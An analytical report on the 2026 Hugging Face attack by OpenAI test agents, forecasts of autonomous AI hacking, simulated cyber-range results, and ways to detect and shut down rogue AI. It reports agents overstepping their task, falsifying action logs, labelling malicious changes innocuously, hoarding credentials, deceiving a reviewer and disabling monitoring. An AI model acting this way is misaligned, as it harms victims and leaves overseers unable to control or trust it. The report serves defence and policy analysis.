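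Many of those agents noted that the attack was unethical or outside their task and then found reasons to go on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack. Another questioned whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a fellow agent's message to go ahead as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

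Agents also used deception. At least 20% of those METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified part of it in small tests. Agents also gave harmless-sounding labels to malicious changes they made to Hugging Face's systems. METR found that the agents were nearly always trying to fool automated checks and only rarely wrote about hiding from people. That difference is important for judging their aims, but it doesn't much help a company that relies on automated checks to catch intruders.

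The most troubling evidence is that the agents' goal shifted as they worked together. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. One observed that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This resembles the power-seeking agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe. A later group of agents could also continue the work without anyone having copied a model's weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

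On balance, the agents were rogue but not malevolent. They escaped OpenAI's control for days, but they were trying to pass a test. They were also easy to stop once OpenAI knew about them, because they ran on its computers. The Mythos 5 agent that invented a reviewer is harder to classify because it deceived a particular person to get harmful code accepted. But it too was working on a challenge, which AISI had set. It is still unknown what an agent would do if it had a similar group helping it and more to gain. METR had agreed not to investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

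### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol trains or takes tests with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a good reason to let the test continue.

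Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The new safeguards didn't end the problem. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Early in October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This weakens the case for relying on monitoring, which was central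 to OpenAI's response in August.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded to the attack by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and suing the company on 16 November. He accuses it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and rejected talk of science-fiction machines running amok, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warnings in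 May and June support his claim that the attack was predictable. His argument is also compatible with OpenAI's statement that no human directed the attack, since a company can be responsible for an accident it should have foreseen.

Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include incidents as minor as an agent opening a forbidden web page.

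The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged conduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, every defendant would owe $200,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, so the court order would matter far more. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and added safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support his point that the challenge is not unique to OpenAI, but they are no defence if OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

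A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. They went further than California by asking for a halt to AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control the systems they build.

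## How soon: forecasts and doubts, checked against December 2026

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. A HACCA, an agent able to run a long attack campaign alone and avoid shutdown, would be much harder to stop. The policy researchers who coined the term in March 2026 thought one might become technically possible between 2028 and 2030. They based those dates on how quickly AI models were getting better at long tasks, and models have since improved faster than the researchers assumed. A prediction that about 100,000 rogue systems would be running by November 2026 has held up less well.

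### How the researchers reached 2028–2030

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's tests, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. For hacking, the researchers took a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025, doubling every eight months, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

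They then worked out when each horizon would reach a month of one person's work, which they counted as about 192 hours:

- For software, 192 hours is 29 times GPT-5.2's horizon, or 4.9 doublings. At seven months each, that takes 34 months and leads to late 2028.
- For hacking, 192 hours is 144 times the mid-2025 horizon, or 7.2 doublings. At eight months each, that takes 57 months and leads to spring 2030.

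A HACCA needs both kinds of skill because it has to run its own computers and break into other people's. The researchers pointed out that the skill that develops last would set the date, so 2030 is the more relevant end of their range. They called the calculation a rough sketch and warned that the trends might not continue.

They also compared the horizons with how long human attackers take. An intruder takes about 11 hours, on average, from first getting in to trying to take over the system that controls a company's logins. A ransomware gang takes about four days from getting in to locking the victim's files. Models with horizons of several hours could therefore already handle parts of an attack, but whole campaigns can last for months or years.

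### Shorter doubling times

The eight-month figure was already out of date. In February 2026 AISI had privately re-estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at 4.7 months, as it later explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this faster trend predicted. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

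With these doubling times, the researchers' calculations would give about September 2027 for software and spring 2028 for hacking. The newer figures are for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, so these dates assume that the 50% horizons have grown at the same rate.

### Ten hackers for three months

A month of one person's work is a low bar for a system that, by the researchers' own definition, must at least match ten experienced hackers working for several months. Ten people working for three months put in about 5,000 hours. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more when it tested the model in March 2026, so the number of doublings still needed is:

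log₂(5,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 8.3

With a doubling time of four months, this would take 33 months, until December 2028. With a doubling time of seven months, it would take 58 months, until January 2031.

| Work the system must match | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for one month, as the researchers counted it | 192 | 3.6 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
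| One person for three months | 500 | 5.0 | November 2027 | February 2029 |
| Ten people for three months | 5,000 | 8.3 | December 2028 | January 2031 |
| Ten people for six months | 10,000 | 9.3 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

Assuming a six-month campaign instead of a three-month one hardly changes the forecast, because twice the work needs only one more doubling of the horizon. The doubling time matters much more, since the horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months but only about threefold if it doubles every seven.

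### Why the sum may mislead

A system that fails half the time would struggle to complete a long campaign. GPT-5.2's time horizon fell from 6 hours and 34 minutes to 55 minutes when METR required 80% success instead of 50%, a sevenfold drop, or 2.8 doublings. If the same gap applies to later models, requiring 80% success delays the projected dates from December 2028 to November 2029 and from January 2031 to September 2032. Even at 80%, a system would complete ten such tasks in a row only 11% of the time.

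Attackers can often try again, though. The HACCA researchers noted that a model with a low success rate may still be useful if each attempt uses few resources. A failed exploit may waste only some computing time, but a clumsy data theft can alert the victim and end the campaign.

The calculation also starts from a time horizon that nobody has measured well. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and AISI has a similar problem. Only six of its hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had to limit how much text a model could process per task because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. If Mythos Preview's true horizon is 32 hours, every date in the table moves four to seven months earlier.

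The tasks are less messy than real attacks. AISI's are self-contained exercises, such as finding the flaw in one program, with no defender responding during the attempt. AISI times experts on only about a third of its tasks and estimates how long they would take on the rest.

The most serious problem may be treating a team's effort as one long task, when ten hackers would divide up a campaign. If it split neatly into a hundred jobs of 50 hours each, a model would need only a 50-hour horizon. The calculation would then give October 2026 if horizons double every four months, or early 2027 if they double every seven. But if half of those jobs failed, something would have to notice the failures, reassign the work and stick to a plan for months. In July, OpenAI's agents organised themselves without being told to, but one of them mistook 40 seconds of silence for consent.

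The same trends can give any date from October 2026 to September 2032, depending on the assumptions. This is good evidence that HACCAs aren't decades away if progress continues at anything like its present rate, but the range is too wide to predict a particular year well.

### What the models did to simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, give more direct evidence. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better and also completed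 Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems.

Both ranges were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The new range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in.

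| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

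AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had solved the test the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate in these conditions is very probably above 75%, though not necessarily 100%.

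The models received only a goal. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen a model do in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The HACCA definition allows a budget of up to $1 million, which would pay for almost 6,000 runs at $168. Some coverage contrasted the five months AISI spent building the range with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run of just over five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly points out that building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the contrast doesn't compare people with AI at the same task.

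AISI had disabled the models' hacking safeguards. Mathur emphasises in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in AISI's set-up had also put the models further inside the network than intended, though still without any passwords. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond. It also lacked the cloud services most companies use, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

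Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

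The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the range as built, since a better harness or a larger budget could only help. It may not hold for a real company of the same kind, where someone might have noticed the intruder within 15 hours. A HACCA also has to stay hidden for weeks and keep its own computers running, and Zero Energy tested neither. But OpenAI counts a model as a critical hacking danger if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, the results show the Astra models can do this.

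### How soon anyone could download such a model

No company can cut off a malevolent AI system that runs on an open-weight model, so the delay before open-weight models catch up with the strongest models overall matters a great deal.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that delay in July 2026. The best open-weight model for hacking at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and as well on the ranges as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in most of 2025. The HACCA researchers had assumed three months, which was somewhat too pessimistic.

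Safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered AISI's testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. A full-length run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. That forecast follows from the delay measured before Mythos Preview, but AISI cautions that this delay doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the larger jumps since then. Running such a model may also take far more hardware than most criminals have.

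### A prediction of 100,000 rogue systems

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) predicts how AI systems that copy themselves without human control would spread. It builds on AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by other forecasters. In its scenario, developers build the first AI capable of copying itself without human control in early 2026. About six months later, someone publishes the weights of a capable enough model, and people start releasing copies, sometimes with cryptocurrency to help them start operating. About 100,000 are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027.

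Of the 100,000 AI systems, 70% are trying to make money, 20% are fighting for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% aim to cause destruction. He calls all of them rogue, even though many still send money to the people who launched them. Those sent out deliberately to steal or sabotage would be released systems. The destructive group alone would contain about 3,000 malevolent AI systems.

He was roughly right about the first step. By May 2026, Air and colleagues had gotten an open-weight model to copy itself between machines, though only onto targets with planted flaws. But none of the year's main public investigations documented a self-sustaining population. The closest case was the ARTEX operation, which Amazon called "self-sustaining", but its operators were still giving it instructions. Engadget raised the possibility that rogue AI was behind the autumn's attacks on government agencies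 and companies, but offered no evidence. The Jakarta Post described the attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK ministry as AI-assisted.

This is strong evidence against a population as large as Ånestrand's. If each copy needed $48 of computing a day, as in the illustrative budget for a rogue agent, 100,000 copies would cost about $1.75 billion a year. That is 60% of the email fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2023. Banks, cloud companies and victims would very probably have noticed thefts on that scale.

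A small population is much harder to rule out. If each copy had a one-in-1,000 chance of being noticed, recognised and reported by now, 100,000 copies would have led to about 100 reports, but with 100 copies there would be a 90% chance of none. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and copies of the same system might all be hidden in the same way, which would make the absence of reports even less informative. A victim could also easily mistake a released system for a criminal's agent.

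Ånestrand's timeline predicted rogue AI populations too early, and AISI's forecast underestimated how quickly hacking ability would improve. Both errors make sense if models are learning to break into networks much sooner than they can support themselves afterwards. The absence of the predicted 100,000 rogue AIs is not evidence that the hacking forecasts are exaggerated.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

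In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for expecting slower change. They distinguished what a model can do from what people and organisations do with it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread over decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and people need evidence that a system is reliable before they trust it. They considered catastrophe from misaligned AI the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

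This is a good argument about hospitals and banks but a weaker one about criminals, who don't need a regulator's permission or a reliable product. The hacker using Cairn failed at most sites but still broke into more than 100 companies. ARTEX also spread among criminals so quickly that the FBI issued a warning roughly three months after their first known use of it. Slow adoption may even help attackers, because organisations that are slow to use AI also tend to be slow to install patches.

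The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for them because it happened during a test, so nobody had to adopt anything. But their argument applies to a system that has to support itself for months. Such a system would need reliability that takes a long time to achieve, and it couldn't call its makers when something broke.

### The argument that rogue AI is a distraction

Some critics think that talk of rogue AI distracts from the harm people are already doing with AI. In 2023, Nature's editors made this argument about AI in general, asking people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing problems. In cybersecurity, people were behind every attack by criminals or spies in 2025 and 2026 for which investigators identified a purpose.

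Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about those risks but not less worried about immediate harms. The experiments covered public opinion, so they don't show how governments divide their budgets, where money for one problem can leave less for another.

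Much of the work to defend against rogue AI also protects against people who use AI in attacks. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to patch flaws within hours, take unnecessary systems off the internet and rehearse their recovery from an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. It would help as much against a teenager with a chatbot as against a HACCA. The distraction objection is stronger against work that is useful only if an AI goes rogue, such as plans for tracking copies that may never exist. A modest amount of that work still seems justified, because it would be hard to start in the middle of an outbreak.

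### The argument that goals don't arise by themselves

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have a survival instinct because evolution favoured ancestors who had one. AI didn't evolve that way, so in their view it has no reason to want power unless somebody designs it to.

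The computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply is that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot needs only a task and enough understanding to see what could prevent it, not a survival instinct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved a little like this, since some collected passwords and access in case these proved useful. But they did this during one test and had been trained to persist, which is far from having a harmful goal that lasts for months.

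Zador and LeCun's argument therefore still gives some reason to doubt the threat from rogue systems, but not the threat from released systems, because the person who releases one supplies the goal.

### Whether "long-term" is still the right word

The hacking capability of AI systems is mostly a present concern rather than a long-term one. AI agents were already breaking into poorly defended companies in 2026, and AISI's tests suggest that some better-defended ones are within reach. It is still unclear whether a model can evade an alert security team or keep a campaign going for months. Extrapolations put months-long campaigns a few years away, and AISI says there is "currently no evidence" that progress in hacking will slow down.

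The label "long-term" never fitted harmful goals in AI systems very well. Anyone could type a harmful goal into an agent in 2023, as the user behind ChaosGPT did. A lasting harmful goal that nobody planned might appear next year or never, and nobody has measured a trend, such as a doubling time, that could be used to predict when. The experiments on misalignment give reasons to look for such a goal but can't show when one might appear.

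"Long-term" still fits survival best, though it probably means years. The HACCA researchers estimated that a first system would need tens to hundreds of the most powerful AI chips. They also cited research showing that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100 chips today would need between four and 13 in three years, which would be much easier to rent or steal.

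## Whether defenders could find such a system and stop it

The main practical objection to the idea that a malevolent AI system could last is that other people control the resources it would need and can take them away. Even if it needed only a few chips, it would need them the whole time it ran, along with a network connection, exploits that still worked, and money for whatever it couldn't steal. Security teams find, isolate and remove malware every day, and they would presumably do the same to an AI system on rented or stolen machines.

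The objection fits the Hugging Face attack, which ended after Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI stopped its tests. But those agents ran on one company's computers. In 2024, METR argued that shutdown would be hard for copies spread over many hidden sites, where closing one leaves the others running.

### What the system needs, and who can cut it off

Computing power matters most for stopping such a system, because the model can't run without it. A cloud company can close a rented account, and the owner of a hijacked machine can unplug it. But they first have to know that something is wrong, and cloud companies usually check little more than whether a new customer can pay. The HACCA paper calls for stricter identity checks that also cover AI agents. It suggests that a cloud company could suspend a suspicious account on early evidence but cut the power to a whole cluster only when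 the danger is clear. In serious cases, it recommends a physical switch on the site over a digital one, which a system good at hacking might sabotage.

AI companies are best placed to find and stop such a system because they own the machines their agents run on. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its May finding that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

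Copies of a system also need the internet to reach new targets and one another. An internet provider can isolate an infected network or discard its traffic, although this may disconnect innocent customers on the same network.

Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges can cut off such a system's money. The HACCA researchers suggest that only registered agents should be able to open accounts or make large payments, with similar checks when an agent converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. They expect large platforms to comply more readily than small ones. But payment firms can do little about a system that steals its computing power. Guan and colleagues point out that each new machine their worm infects costs the attacker nothing.

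A software vendor's patch makes an exploit useless, but only on machines whose owners install it. Vendors can do even less about weak passwords and careless settings, which owners have to fix themselves.

Defenders can cut off any single copy of such a system in several ways, but cutting off every copy is much harder. Efforts against ordinary online crime have had mixed results. The US Justice Department once got a warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers, but it would need other governments' help to do the same abroad. Investigators can sometimes find servers hidden behind the anonymity network Tor, and one researcher estimated that a 90% chance of locating a particular server within a month would cost about $80,000. But some large botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have survived years of police action, and illegal marketplaces have reopened within months of being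 closed.

The HACCA researchers think rogue systems might end up as the "roaches of the internet", which constant pressure keeps from multiplying but never eliminates. That seems a reasonable guess for systems that have to steal or rent everything they use. The researchers also consider a worse case, in which a corrupt official or a hostile government shelters such a system in exchange for money or intelligence. They call this highly speculative, because the system would need to be a very good negotiator as well as a good hacker.

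### Why large models are conspicuous

A large model takes up about a terabyte and needs several expensive chips working together to run. If a data centre let only 10 gigabytes a day leave for unapproved destinations, a thief would need about 100 days to get the weights out. By then the company might well have a better model. The limit would not protect the harness or an agent's 50 kilobytes of instructions.

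An agent can avoid hosting a large model by sending its requests to a company that runs one, but that company can then see the requests and refuse them. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint" (inference means running a trained model). Only a few cloud companies run the strongest models, so their networks are a good place to look for an agent that depends on these models.

Small open-weight models weaken both points. Anyone can download their weights, so nobody has to smuggle them out, and no AI company sees the requests when the model runs on a captured machine. Guan and colleagues deliberately left commercial models out of their worm to show this. They conclude that even perfect controls at the AI companies would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping it.

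This is true of the AI companies, but the owners of the captured machines still have some power to find the worm and stop it. A small model makes more mistakes than a large one, such as retrying an attack that has already failed. The worm sent its model hundreds of requests for every target, and all that work has to run on somebody's graphics chip. An office might notice a chip that was busy all night, though a laboratory that trains models probably wouldn't. The copies on smaller devices depend on a machine that has the model. If a network has only two or three such machines, cleaning those first could leave many of the other copies unable to plan an attack.

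Some proposals would build a shutdown control into AI chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 plan from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on the chip. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated tampering, and governments would have to agree to put the technology in every cutting-edge chip. Even then, the plan would do little about the ordinary graphics cards already in people's homes.

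Companies are also building off switches for their own agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the login credentials the agent needs. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. These tools could keep a company's agent from becoming a rogue system, but they can't stop agents that criminals run on their own machines.

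### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

The HACCA researchers don't expect any single measure to stop a capable system, so they propose four layers. Delaying means keeping dangerous models away from attackers for longer, which gives everyone else time to prepare. Defending means making targets harder to break into, detecting means finding the system early, and disrupting means taking away what it needs. The table gives one measure for each.

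| Layer | Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Cap the amount of data that can leave a data centre | Simple to enforce, according to the researchers, but no help once weights are public |
| Defend | Have AI test a company's systems by trying to break in | The security company XBOW says its system matched a tester with over 20 years' experience on about 100 exercises, in 28 minutes instead of 40 hours |
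| Detect | Set up decoys that attract agents and record what they do | In one experiment, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys; Symantec and Amazon have caught criminals' agents this way |
| Disrupt | Close the accounts an attacker uses to reach a model | Anthropic ended the 2025 espionage campaign this way, after about ten days |

The evidence is strongest for decoys, which have worked against criminals' agents as well as in experiments. They show that an agent exists and how it behaves, but not how many other copies are running or where. Closing accounts has also worked in practice, though only against people who depended on a company's model. XBOW's result comes from its own comparison on set exercises, and fast testing doesn't guarantee that a company will fix the flaws it finds.

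The researchers are more doubtful about a fifth idea, planting text that confuses a hostile agent or makes it abandon its task. Testers usually need hundreds or thousands of attempts to find text that reliably works on a model, but a defender might meet the agent only briefly. Open-weight models make this easier, because a defender who works out which one an agent uses can download a copy and practise on it.

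### What the worm's makers recommend

Guan and colleagues' first recommendation is to look for a worm's typical behavior. Their own worm kept contacting other machines through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to the computers it captured, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Security software can watch for all of this. But the researchers did not design their prototype to hide, partly to make their work less useful to criminals, and they warn that a criminal's worm might not leave the same signs.

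They put more weight on measures that don't require anyone to recognise the worm. Companies can use AI to find their own weaknesses first, and can remove software they don't need. They can also require every user and machine to prove its identity for each request, even inside the company network, and divide the network so a captured computer can reach only a few others.

Dividing the network could be particularly effective because it limits how many targets each copy can reach. Palisade measured a 33% success rate for a small model. At that rate, a copy that can reach only two suitable targets produces an average of 0.67 successors, so the outbreak will die out unless a copy gets into another part of the network.

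Nobody has yet tested these measures against the worm, whose test network had no divisions and no defenders. The evidence for them comes from how well they work against human intruders and older malware. That evidence is fairly good, because the worm also has to use passwords and flaws to move between machines.

The researchers also worry about prototypes escaping from laboratories. They want independent reviewers to check a team's plan for containing such a worm, separately from any review of the team's scientific results, and they want minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and off switches.

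### Looking for rogue systems from outside

Most of these defences depend on companies watching their own networks. Bollinger and colleagues asked what outsiders could learn from open sources, such as public records of who registered a web address or which server hosts it. They interviewed 14 specialists from fields including cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave.

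They rate each trace by how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Conversations that users publish, in which an AI system appears to deceive or manipulate them, score high on both. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has collected hundreds of incidents from such conversations. The specialists also recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use state-level skill for a trivial aim. They thought working at inhuman speed or without breaks was a weak sign, because it is easy to imitate.

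Unexpected connections or copies across the internet would be the most important evidence of a self-copying system, but they are among the hardest to collect. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of spotting them as low, rising to high only if regulators can get data that companies keep private. They rate the feasibility of spotting traffic to the companies that run large models as medium. An agent on its owner's hardware leaves the least evidence for outsiders to find, and a released system with a small open-weight model would probably leave about as little.

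False alarms would also make such a system hard to find. Suppose one cloud account in a million belongs to a rogue agent, and a detector catches 99% of such accounts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for the one real case. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem. An analyst would need several independent signs before asking a cloud company to cut off a customer.

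Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods on a real loss of control, because none had been confirmed when they published in June 2026. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later supports their warning that the most useful evidence is often private. The messages between the agents were on OpenAI's systems, where no outsider could have read them. The researchers want an international monitoring body, funded from outside the AI industry, that could combine public traces with data from cloud companies. Combining these sources seems more promising than using open sources alone, which the researchers describe as a complement to other methods.

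### AI can write patches faster than people install them

AI also gives defenders a chance to fix flaws before an attacker finds them. In the final of a 2025 DARPA contest, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 86% of the flaws and patched 68%, at an average of 45 minutes and $152 per task. Google's CodeMender, which finds and patches flaws, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months.

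These results are good evidence that AI can make repairs cheaper, but organisations must install a repair before it protects them. According to figures the HACCA researchers take from Verizon's 2024 data breach report, organisations needed 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after an average of five days. These figures predate exploit_agent, a system discovered by Google that used newly released patches to write exploits.

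Slow patching matters more here than faster exploits. Suppose organisations patch half of their remaining exposed machines every 55 days. After one day, 99% of the machines are still exposed, and after five days, 94%. An attacker who cuts preparation from five days to one therefore finds only about 5% more machines exposed. If organisations patched half of their machines in five days instead of 55, the share still exposed on the fifth day would fall from 94% to 50%.

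The same assumption gives a rough idea of how long a worm could keep growing in the earlier example, where each copy reaches ten targets and defenders have to secure about 70% of the machines to make the outbreak shrink.

| Time to patch half of the exposed machines | Time to patch 70% |
|---|---|
| 55 days | 96 days |
| 5 days | 9 days |
| 12 hours | 21 hours |

The Toronto worm reached half of its test network in about five days, so even patching at the middle row's speed might be too slow. The bottom row is close to the British advice to patch within hours. All three rows overstate defenders' chances against a worm that can switch to a different flaw.

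Many organisations can't patch within hours. A hospital can't take its medical systems down whenever a vendor publishes an update, and a regional water company may not have anyone to check whether the update will break its equipment. The HACCA researchers expect the market to supply better tools for rich companies but not for organisations like these. They want public and charitable money for less glamorous software that lists what an organisation owns, tests whether patches are compatible, and ranks them by urgency.

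More patches could even make the slowest organisations worse off for a while. Attackers can learn what a flaw was from its patch, as exploit_agent's design demonstrates, so many more AI-written patches would give them more to study while these organisations fell further behind. AI-run defence will probably still help overall, since flaws repaired before release never need a patch. But a malevolent AI system could survive without breaking into the best-defended companies if it found enough suitable computers in slower organisations.

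### Last resorts

If all this failed, governments would have very few good options. Vermeer (2025) studied three possible responses for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that an AI system had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened a catastrophe. He considered only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

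The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The public could lose electricity and communications, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse might also harm the AI system less than the public. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so computers in a data centre might survive.

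Another option is to shut down the internet. The government could try to make the largest network operators stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. It could also target the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers are based in the United States, but stored copies of the addresses would keep most sites reachable for about a day. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

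Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies. It would contain the AI system but not remove it, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

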